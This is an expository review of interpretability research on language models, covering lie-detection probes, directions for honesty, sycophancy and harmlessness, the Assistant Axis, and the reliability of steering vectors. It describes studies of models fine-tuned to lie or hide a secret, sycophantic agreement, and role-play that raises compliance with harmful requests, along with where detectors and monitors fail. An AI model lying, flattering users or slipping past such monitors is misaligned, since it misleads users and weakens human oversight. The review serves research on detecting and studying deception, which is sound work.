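The judge scored 0.82 on learned lies. This comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

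The probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it, the instruction probe still performed at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

Tests on models fine-tuned to lie need an additional control, because a detector may be responding only to the text of the transcript. Al Zami and colleagues therefore had the original model read the same transcripts. On Llama's trigger-phrase datasets, the knowledge direction scored about 0.94 in both the fine-tuned and the original model, so the text alone could explain the result. For the gender secret, it scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original. But the band for random directions reached 0.824,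 and on Mistral the knowledge direction scored only 0.440.

### Role-play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a lie if it contradicts the ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a character who believes the answer, such as a flat-earther. They argue that users receive the same false information either way.

Most of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when only the false answers came after a character prompt. When both answers came after that prompt, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and one trained on stories about liars fell from 0.94 to 0.82. In this second setup, the true answer was also less likely than the false one and disobeyed the prompt.

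Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that many of the probes had learned to detect obedience or likelihood. In their test where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked answers backwards in other tests. But obedience cannot fully explain the results, because a probe trained on the large DolusChat dataset scored only 0.03 on the formatting test but stayed at 0.90 when both answers followed the character prompt.

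### One detector or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of statements explained only 2.5%.

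Over ten test datasets, a probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the probes designed for particular kinds of deception, such as evasion or concealment, raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made this choice after seeing the test results, which inflates the figure. In a fairer test on artificial data for 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for a given kind beat the standard one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

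The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies also gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the 16 kinds share a smaller number of underlying directions.

Combining training data does not reliably produce a general detector either. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the mixture was not the best training data for any of their four test datasets. More access to the model may not help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that using more layers did not always improve detection of unfamiliar kinds of lie, though using larger probes did. Separate detectors are therefore reasonable when an operator knows which kind of deception to expect, but they give little assurance about other kinds.

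### What an honesty direction would have to represent

Lying is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it asserts, and a single direction can represent this only if the model has already compared the two. Let k be 1 if the model knows an answer and −1 if it does not, and let s be 1 if it claims to know and −1 if it denies knowing. Suppose that the activations contain k and s but nothing about whether they match. A linear probe then computes a score of the form ak + bs + c:

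| Case | k | s | Score | Score if a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claim | 1 | 1 | a + b + c | 0 |
| Honest denial | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c | 0 |
| False denial | 1 | −1 | a − b + c | 2 |
| False claim (a bluff) | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c | −2 |

The two honest scores add up to 2c, and so do the two dishonest ones. Therefore, no choice of a, b and c can make both kinds of lie score higher than both kinds of honest answer. The probe in the last column detects every false denial but gives bluffs the lowest score.

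Liars' Bench tests false denials of knowledge but has no matching bluffs, so a probe like this would do well on it. Al Zami and colleagues' combined detector may work this way, since it adds the knowledge direction to a role-play direction that responds to the words of a denial. It scored 0.909 on all of Llama's answers in the dataset and 0.787 on the identical ones.

Simple true/false datasets cannot reveal this problem because belief and truth nearly always coincide in them. The same limitation applies to von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, the most robust in their tests. They discarded every question that the assistant normally got wrong, so a probe could pass by detecting factual truth, without representing the model's beliefs or whether a statement conflicts with them.

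A better test would include bluffs as well as false denials, and true statements that the model believes to be false. If one direction ranked all these lies above honest answers with the same wording, that would be good evidence that the model represents dishonesty itself. The directions tested so far can be explained by narrower properties, such as factual truth, knowledge of an answer, obedience or speaking style.

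## How alignment-related concepts lie relative to one another

A direction built from flatterers and blunt critics detected some of Llama's lies better than one built from deceptive characters. This would be expected if sycophancy and dishonesty lay on the same axis, running from a good assistant to a bad one. Researchers have measured the angles between directions for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the qualities developers often use to describe a good assistant. They have also mapped sycophancy and the assistant character.

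### What a table of angles can show

Suppose several concept directions have length 1, and each is the sum of a component they all share and a component of its own that is perpendicular to all the other components. The cosine between any two directions is then the fraction of each one's squared length that comes from the shared component, so a cosine of 0.4 means the shared component contributes 40%. If "alignment" were a single direction, the cosines would be near 1 between good qualities and near −1 between good and bad ones.

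A shared component can also come from the choice of examples. Suppose a researcher finds directions for two unrelated concepts by subtracting the same neutral average n from their averages a and b. If a, b and n are perpendicular and equally long,

(a − n)·(b − n) = |n|²,

and each difference has a squared length of 2|n|². The cosine is therefore 0.5, although a and b have nothing in common. An experiment in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) produced almost exactly this figure. Probes for six non-moral contrasts that used the same 40 neutral statements had a mean cosine of 0.53. Moral probes, each with its own matched set of contrasting statements, had a mean cosine of only 0.26.

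Even a real shared component may have little to do with ethics. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all 14 models it covers, a single direction influenced moral judgements, judgements about other norms and purely descriptive judgements. The component shared by "honest" and "harmless" could similarly represent general approval.

### Helpful, honest and harmless directions

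In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these qualities in attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. They trained probes on every head's output at the end of an answer and, for each quality, selected the 15% of heads whose probes were most accurate. When a head was selected for two qualities, they measured the angle between its directions for those qualities. The table gives the mean angle, with the standard deviation across heads in brackets.

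| Model | Harmless and helpful | Helpful and honest | Harmless and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8° (12.5°) | 83.5° (10.2°) | 93.8° (8.7°) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9° (8.4°) | 83.1° (8.7°) | 94.4° (6.9°) |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7° (15.0°) | 79.8° (11.7°) | 87.2° (10.4°) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1° (12.6°) | 79.0° (10.0°) | 88.6° (9.7°) |

In all four models, a head's output is a vector of 128 numbers. The angle between two random vectors of this size averages 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 5, so the right angle between harmlessness and honesty is what we would expect by chance. The angle between harmlessness and helpfulness is more notable, at about four to five standard deviations below 90 degrees. The angle between helpfulness and honesty falls in between. An angle of 80 or 83 degrees would be unremarkable in a single head, but these are averages over 53 to 117 heads per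 model, and all four averages are below 90.

The angles between the harmlessness and honesty directions also vary more from head to head than angles between random vectors would. The two directions may be partly aligned in some heads and partly opposed in others, which an average near 90 degrees would hide. Alternatively, the outputs may effectively occupy fewer than 128 dimensions. Angles between random vectors in about 33 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

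The labels may explain much of the pattern. Ma and colleagues compared replies that people had preferred or rejected for harmlessness, and replies with high or low ratings for helpfulness, so both labels record approval of a reply. The honesty label records whether an answer is correct, on questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to an earthworm cut in half. The angles may therefore reflect the difference between approval and factual truth.

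Angles between head outputs are also less meaningful than angles in the residual stream. Like the angles between keys, they can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

The overlap between the lists of heads does not have this problem. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each list contains about 154, and two unrelated lists would share about 23. The actual lists shared 86 to 95. The three qualities therefore tend to be readable from the same heads, though these heads may just carry a lot of information about the answer in general.

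Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found more evidence of a shared axis in the residual stream. They studied seven traits in four instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They then took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts at the last token before the answer.

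The traits formed two groups. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) had average cosines with one another of 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. Their average cosines with the second group (sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence) ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. These cosines are too far from zero to be due to chance, but the vectors in the first group share only about a quarter to two fifths of their squared length. The second group is even looser, with an average cosine of 0.37 in Gemma and only 0.01 in Qwen.

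Each trait had its own opposing prompts, so a shared set of neutral examples cannot explain these cosines. The wording of the prompts may explain some of them. One prompt for the opposite of power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so power-seeking and corrigibility were bound to point in somewhat opposite directions. Nghiem and colleagues also recorded the activations before the model answered, so their directions reflect the traits the model was told to have, which may differ from how it then behaved.

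This difference probably explains why honesty looks unrelated to harmlessness in one study but is grouped with it in the other. An instruction to be honest may well evoke the general idea of a good assistant, which includes being harmless, while a correct answer about earthworms does not.

Whether the directions for sycophancy and honesty have a positive or negative cosine similarity can also depend on what "honesty" includes. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares a sycophancy direction with directions for six broad personality traits in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion, but it also had a notable positive similarity to Honesty-Humility, probably because that trait includes modesty. These results are preliminary.

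### Agreement, sycophancy and praise

"Sycophancy" also covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement if the user says 6 and it repeats that. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

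Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight adapted from Marks and Tegmark's true/false statements. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They also varied the praise independently of whether the user was right.

For each behaviour at each layer, they computed a difference of means in each dataset, scaled the nine resulting vectors to length 1, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the rows' squared length each captures. The leading directions span a subspace for the behaviour, and the first is the best single summary of the nine vectors. The cosine between two behaviours' first directions measures how similar the behaviours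 are across datasets.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was about 0.07. They partly converged again after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

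Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations. A simpler account is possible, however. Suppose that agreeing rather than disagreeing moves the activation from −A to A on one axis, and that giving a true rather than a false answer moves it from −T to T on a perpendicular axis. Sycophantic agreement is then at (A, −T) and genuine agreement at (A, T). If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the difference of means for each behaviour is parallel to its own position, so

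cosine = (A² − T²) / (A² + T²).

T is about 7% of A when the cosine is 0.99 and about 93% when it is 0.07. The split would therefore appear if the model first represented whether the answer matched the user's claim and only later represented whether it was true. This fits evidence from other models that truth becomes readable in the middle layers. The split would not require any representation of sycophancy beyond agreement and falsehood. Researchers could test this explanation by removing a general truth direction from the activations, which should make the two agreement directions similar again.

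The low cosines for praise are evidence against a single broad direction for wanting to please the user. But Vennemeyer and colleagues added the praise to the replies themselves, so the praise direction may represent flattering words more than a tendency to flatter. A cosine just under 0.2 would be well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the directions may still overlap somewhat.

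Nearly perpendicular directions can affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction for sycophancy with directions for roles such as skeptic and judge, and all the cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. Adding the directions for three critical roles still reduced the models' preference for the user's opinion. The reduction was 68% as large as the sycophancy direction's in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as large in Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen result is weaker evidence than the 98% suggests, because random vectors of the same length also reduced the preference. The angle between the two kinds of direction doesn't show whether they work through the same later layers or different ones.

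### The Assistant Axis

A character combines many traits, such as honesty. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations separately for the fully and partly in-character answers, so a role could produce two vectors.

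They then applied principal component analysis to these role vectors. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The first component was very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, for example, the second ran roughly from collective characters, such as a hive, to individual ones.

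The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model in its default character minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. Its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. In Qwen, traits near the Assistant end included "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", while those near the other end included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic".

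The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range from the edge of the first component, but at least 27% from either edge on each of the next nine. The Assistant is better described as a region than as a direction because it is extreme in one respect and moderate in several others. Moving further along the axis therefore does not by itself produce a better Assistant. Lu and colleagues think that a single linear direction is probably an inadequate description of the character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only to measure how far a model has moved towards role-play.

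When the base version of Gemma processed the same answers, its principal components were nearly identical to those of the instruct version. The model therefore seems to have learned the space of characters from ordinary text, and further training may then have placed the Assistant within it.

Models can leave the Assistant's region without anyone asking them to play a role. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user, and measured the projection onto the axis at every turn. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

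The latest user message had the most influence on the model's position on the axis, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the Assistant's range.

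Coding may be less stabilising in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found that persona drift was common in long coding sessions, though it varied greatly between models. One of its sessions had 1,242 turns. The benchmark scores the style of the models' replies, not their activations, so it does not show whether the models also moved along the Assistant Axis.

Distance from the Assistant end of the axis is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, and models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character,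 but other coordinates are needed to identify the new one.

### The same axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues extracted the axis only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in Qwen3-32B with 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish.

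Sampling error explains little of this. Two separate extractions of the axis had a cosine of 0.97 with each other in English and 0.89 in Swahili. If both languages had the same underlying axis, the expected cosine between the English and Swahili extractions would be about √(0.97 × 0.89) = 0.93, far above the observed 0.38. The axis was generally closer to the English one in languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.77). Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.62.

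Some of the difference may come from the prompts, which a language model translated and no human checked. Qwen was also worse at playing roles in languages with less text, with 82% of its answers fully in character in the best-resourced languages and 38% in the least-resourced. Yoo and colleagues used only fully in-character answers for the main comparison, but the trend was the same when they included all answers.

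A threshold transferred to other languages even less well than the direction did. Lu and colleagues had set a minimum projection for the Assistant's normal range in English. The default Assistant fell below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor using this threshold would flag the model's ordinary behaviour in Spanish or Swahili as a departure from the Assistant.

### One direction, a family or a region

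The evidence counts against a single alignment direction. Even when researchers define the good traits through similar prompts, most of each trait's direction is specific to that trait. Refusal also appears to involve several independent directions.

The individual traits are better described as a family of directions that only partly resemble one another. Membership in the family depends on the labels. Honesty belongs when the labels track an instruction to be honest, but hardly at all when they track factual accuracy. The assistant character is more accurately described as a region, because it depends on a combination of positions along several axes.

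The two descriptions are compatible. Trait directions can serve as coordinates, and limits on each coordinate, such as a minimum for honesty and a maximum for sycophancy, can define the acceptable region. The limits have to be separate because a combined score can hide a decline in one trait. If the harmlessness reading rises by 3 and the honesty reading falls by 1, their average still rises by 1.

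How much the trait directions have in common is uncertain because these studies used different models, texts and layers. They also relied on ordinary cosines, which high-variance axes can inflate. Researchers could get a better estimate by measuring all the traits on the same answers in one model, using whitened cosines and a comparison direction for general approval. If removing that direction eliminated most of the shared component, the similarity between the traits would mainly reflect approval.

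## What steering experiments show

Researchers steer a model to find out whether it uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. They usually add a multiple of a concept vector v to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

A change in behaviour does not by itself show that the concept was responsible. Any large push can disturb a model, as random vectors did in Kelkar and colleagues' sycophancy experiments with Qwen, so the vector must be compared with a random one of the same length. The output must also remain coherent, because a model may stop flattering people only because it is producing gibberish. Perplexity, a common measure of coherence, is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words of ordinary text. Tests on unrelated tasks show whether the vector damages other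 abilities. For example, in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Even with these checks, the result holds only for the contexts tested. Adding one vector to Gemma, for instance, had opposite effects before and after a long conversation about chakras.

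### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector for honesty passes all these tests, it is tempting to conclude that it is the model's representation of honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this does not follow, because many other vectors would have had the same effect. For small steps, the model's output changes roughly in proportion to the step:

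o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here o is the list of scores for every possible next token, and J (the Jacobian) is a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of h. Suppose changing h along some direction v₀ doesn't affect the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

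For example, suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the model's preference for the honest answer depends only on their sum. In ordinary texts, the activations for honest and dishonest answers differ by (1, 0). Adding this vector raises the sum by 1. Adding (−1, 1) leaves the sum unchanged, so if we add it twice to (1, 0), the result, (−1, 2), also raises the sum by 1. The two steering vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 2) have identical effects, but their cosine is −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. Someone who saw only the model's answers could not tell which vector matches how the model represents honesty. Someone who saw the activations could, because only (1, 0) is the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Evidence from activations can therefore favour one vector over another even when behaviour does not distinguish them.

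In a real model the equivalence is only approximate. J has one row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so every direction may change the scores at least slightly. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one question may have one on the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different vectors can steer a model equally well, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, added it to the activations at the middle layer, and had separate classifiers score the model's answers to 100 new prompts. They then repeated the test with a random perpendicular vector added to the original vector. They compared the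 two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the absolute value of d never went much above 0.25. They conclude that steering works but does not show that a vector represents a concept.

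This conclusion follows from the mathematical argument, but the experiments support it less than the small values of d suggest. In theory, the extra vector should leave every output score unchanged. When Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the scores directly, a perpendicular vector as long as v changed them 54% to 105% as much as v did. The extra vectors therefore affected the output in ways that the trait classifiers largely missed.

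Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more, but a replacement also removes v. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times that length, so adding a vector should have about 0.71 times the effect of a replacement even if the model responds equally to every direction. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. They were lower for Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, as we would expect if Llama responds more strongly to v than to a random vector.

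The comparison with the principal component has a different problem. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if both vectors had strong effects, they should have pushed the trait in opposite directions in about half of the ten comparisons, but they never did. Unless the researchers chose the signs based on their effects, neither vector can have changed the classifiers' scores much.

The results for truthfulness, the trait closest to honesty, are also inconsistent. The d for truthfulness was about 0.09 in the main test but about 0.7 in another test on prompts similar to those used to extract the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the higher figure to noisy classifiers. They acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two models, at one depth each, and their proof covers only small steps. They estimated the inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts,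 without verifying that moving along those directions leaves the output unchanged. They did not test constraints such as sparsity, which might single out one vector.

Independent results support the general point. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a pre-written answer. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, steering with a direction for likely text also changed whether a model labelled statements true or false.

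### What predicts reliable steering

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and the activations used to build the vector help predict which. Braun studied 36 datasets of two-option questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. In one dataset, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the target behaviour is the impatient choice. For each dataset, Braun paired 250 questions once with the target answer and once with the other answer, then computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 13. Braun tested the resulting vector on 500 new questions.

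The main measure was the target answer's score minus the other answer's. Braun averaged this difference over the test questions at each of seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line is the steerability of the behaviour. Because an average can hide failures, Braun also counted the questions on which steering made the target answer less likely.

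One predictor is how closely the individual differences agree. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.97 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average (1, 0) points in the same direction, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average poorly describes what happens on either question.

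The other predictor is separation along the line through the two averages, which *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls the difference-of-means line. Braun projected all the activations onto this line and calculated

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections for the target answers and the other answers, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Across the 36 datasets, both greater agreement and greater separation went with higher steerability and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours also settled sooner as Braun added examples. For most datasets, 100 questions were enough to give a vector with a cosine above 0.9 to the one from 500.

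In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six instruct models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personas, seven concern safety, and five, from Ying and colleagues, concern truthfulness. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across all the models, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

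They also built artificial activations from a known concept direction and a random selection of other features, so they could check how closely the difference of means matched the true direction and which measures tracked that match.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction in artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
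| Agreement of individual differences with the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity (higher if the classes stay separable in few random dimensions) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Number of dimensions over which the differences spread | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai infer that steering works when the data allow an accurate estimate of the concept's direction. However, using artificial data assumes that such a direction exists, which is uncertain for honesty.

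The length of the vector could also account for some of the correlation. Steerability is the effect per unit of α, so a longer vector gives a bigger push at the same α. The signal-to-noise ratio also increases with length. Braun found that more steerable behaviours tended to have larger activation differences. Repeating the comparison with vectors scaled to the same length would show how much separation matters by itself.

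These measures also don't show which concept a vector has captured. For instance, two classes may be well separated because they differ in the word "Yes". Braun cites Tan and colleagues, who traced part of steering's unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, even when the training data were balanced. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their results are correlations and come only from multiple-choice questions, and that they did not test fluency.

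### Angle and length

The strength α is hard to interpret because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0) and α = 5. The activation (0, 5) becomes (5, 5), so its cosine with the concept direction rises from 0 to 0.71 and its length from 5 to 7.1. The longer activation (0, 20) becomes (5, 20), so its cosine rises only to 0.24 and its length only to 20.6. The same α can therefore affect one token's activation much more than another's.

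Some newer methods avoid this by rotating each activation to a chosen cosine with the concept direction without changing its length. They treat activations as if they lay on a sphere. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this assumption on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset on truthfulness, two on sentiment and one on toxicity. Activation lengths were fairly similar in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma, so the activations do not lie exactly on a sphere.

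The length of an activation contained almost no information about these concepts. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the originals, and probes trained on length alone performed close to chance. This supports the idea that the direction of an activation represents the concept.

Length did affect the quality of the output. To study it separately, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each activation with

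h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w),

where r is the original length, s is the concept direction, and w is the direction of the part of h that is perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept, and β multiplies the length. At a high strength (γ = 0.7), increasing β from 1 to 1.2 made perplexity about 1.8 times lower, while the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Keeping the original length was therefore not the safest choice.

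The reason is unclear. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when an activation's length is fixed, a strongly represented concept leaves less room for other information. For γ = 0.7, the perpendicular part shrinks to at most 71% of the activation's original length. But these models rescale the stream before each layer processes it, so the next layer receives nearly the same input for every β. A longer activation mainly makes later layers' updates relatively smaller. In another comparison, restoring the original length after ordinary steering made little difference.

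These findings come from only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through, but they are still a reason to report, along with α, the cosine and length that an intervention produces. Otherwise, an honesty vector may look weaker than a sentiment vector only because it turned the activations less.

### When the straight line leaves the curve

All of these methods assume that a concept has one direction. Ordered quantities often form a curve, because neighbouring values have similar representations and distant values have different ones. Weekdays, for example, form a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. An activation halfway along that line is roughly equally far from all seven days, and perhaps no ordinary prompt about weekdays produces anything like it.

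Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the geometry of activations and outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, then fitted one smooth curve through the averages and another to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves were closely correlated, at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for weekdays, letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, ranging from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

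They then moved the activation from one value to another in 50 small steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. On average over the four tasks, outputs along the curve were about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

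The straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the curve's advantage is at the intermediate points. A full straight step is enough to change "Monday" to "Thursday". The shape of the path matters when a researcher wants a partial change, such as slightly less sycophancy, or doesn't know where the other end is.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, starting with a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent much like the fitted curve (R² between 0.47 and 0.78) and matched straight lines less well (0.23 to 0.42). This is good evidence that the curve affects what the model does, at least on these four tasks.

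Moving activations in a straight line can also change a property that the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely followed the same distribution. The activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from the 300 end of the curve towards the 700 end, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

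But a wide spread can also occur naturally. When the mean of the numbers in a list suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's own predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The states along the straight path may therefore be more like uncertain states than meaningless ones.

The same experiment shows that a direction can separate values on one part of a curve but work less well on another. Probes identified the mean with at least 87% accuracy at every layer. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 became steadily less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Each probe was valid only near the values used to train it. Concepts with intermediate degrees could have the same problem, and a test on only the two extremes would not reveal it.

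### Does the curve belong to the concept?

A curve that appears to represent one quantity may represent another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for two-digit addition and multiplication in three base models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so an apparent curve for the last digit could come from the model's representation of 21.

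They therefore asked four questions about each concept at each layer: whether a probe can read it, whether its activations form a particular shape, whether that shape belongs to the concept, and whether the output depends on the shape. For the third question, they removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. They attributed the shape to the concept only if the evidence for the shape became stronger. For the fourth, they intervened on the directions the shape occupies and on random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

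Of the 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing that could be tested for ownership, only 46 passed all four tests. In 81% of the 1,330, the shape was classed as inherited from related quantities, under a strict rule that also counts a shape as inherited if the removal leaves it unchanged. Inherited and owned shapes influenced the output about equally often. Intervening on the shape's directions had about 61% of the effect of intervening on everything the probe could read, although the shape used at most five dimensions and the probe typically used nine. A successful intervention on a shape therefore does not establish which concept the shape represents, much as successful steering does not identify a vector.

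### How far this applies to honesty and alignment

Nearly all the evidence for curves concerns numbers, dates, letters and probability distributions. Sarfati and colleagues say that their work is limited to numerical settings, and Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts that remain untested in this way. Such concepts have no agreed order of values to fit a curve through. They are also harder to measure from the output, because a single word such as "Wednesday" can identify the model's exact position in the week but no single word can show how honest an answer is.

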